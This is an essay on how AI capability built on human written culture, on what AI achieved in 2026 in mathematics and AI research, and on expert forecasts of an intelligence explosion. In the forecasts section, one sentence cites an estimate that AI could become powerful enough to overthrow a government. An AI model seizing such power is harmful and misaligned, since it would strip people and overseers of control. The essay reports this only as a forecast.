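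This stage is closer to natural selection because the signal can be as simple as right or wrong. A model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to build on. Developers reduce this problem by first training the model on large amounts of computer-generated reasoning. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra estimated in the same conversation that this takes the model about 80% of the way to its final level. Layzell solved a similar problem with evolved circuits by giving them points for producing noise before any of them could oscillate.

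### Did AI get past the barrier to culture?

In Boyd and Richerson's model, the first animal able to copy complex skills finds almost nothing worth copying. AI developers didn't have to start cumulative culture from that point, because they could train language models on what people had written over thousands of years.

The success of language models is good evidence that a species with a large written culture can build intelligent machines. It is much weaker evidence that intelligence is easy to produce from scratch, either by evolution or by engineers with no text to train models on.

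The quality of the text also matters a great deal. Patel describes a study by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from engineering better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. A suitable learner is also necessary, since a dog won't learn to read however much text surrounds it.

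Models now add to the culture they learned from, and other models learn from what they write. Software can be copied exactly, so a skill doesn't die with its inventor, as it can in a small group of animals. But copying can reduce variety. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, worries that many freely available models have learned from Claude's output and now write like Claude. If models also came to share the same ideas, they would have fewer to combine.

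### What AI can do in late 2026

AI can now do some of the work that human invention depends on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. In 30 hours, the model also translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

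Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for more than a century. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

AI also does a growing share of AI research. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The testing organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. invertedpassion cautions that Anthropic kept some of the data out of METR's report and has an interest in appearing to make fast progress,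 because it is about to sell shares to the public.

AI's abilities are uneven. Patel says GPT-6 can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't replace a video editor, and that people still master unfamiliar video games much faster than AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics.

This pattern makes sense given how developers train models. A computer can check a proof, but nobody can reliably score a half-formed question that might lead to a new field in 20 years. Training has little to guide it when partial progress can't be scored. This is a milder form of the problem that kept evolution from producing radio.

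### How soon could AI do everything?

Forecasts differ widely, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is sooner than in an earlier interview with Patel, part of which has the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

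Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest in the 2026 debate, thinks such an explosion is more than 50% likely before 2029 and expects it in 2027. Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. John Schulman thinks that in three to four years AI could surpass top experts at all mental work done on a computer.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, is less confident than Kokotajlo but also thinks it could happen very soon. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Lambert, who is more sceptical, accepts in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that AI is speeding up its own development but doesn't expect this to lead to a sudden takeoff.

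Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep greatly improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect it. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI has fully automated AI research, it will quickly fix weaknesses such as its need for so much data. The supply of chips is growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. But a chip factory takes years to build, so chips could still limit an intelligence explosion that lasted only a few months.

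AI research could also get stuck at a local optimum. When asked for the most likely reason if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036, O'Neill suggested that further progress might require a fundamentally new method that existing AI could not invent. Small changes to today's models would then no longer improve them, and someone would have to find a different design, perhaps one that worked worse at first.
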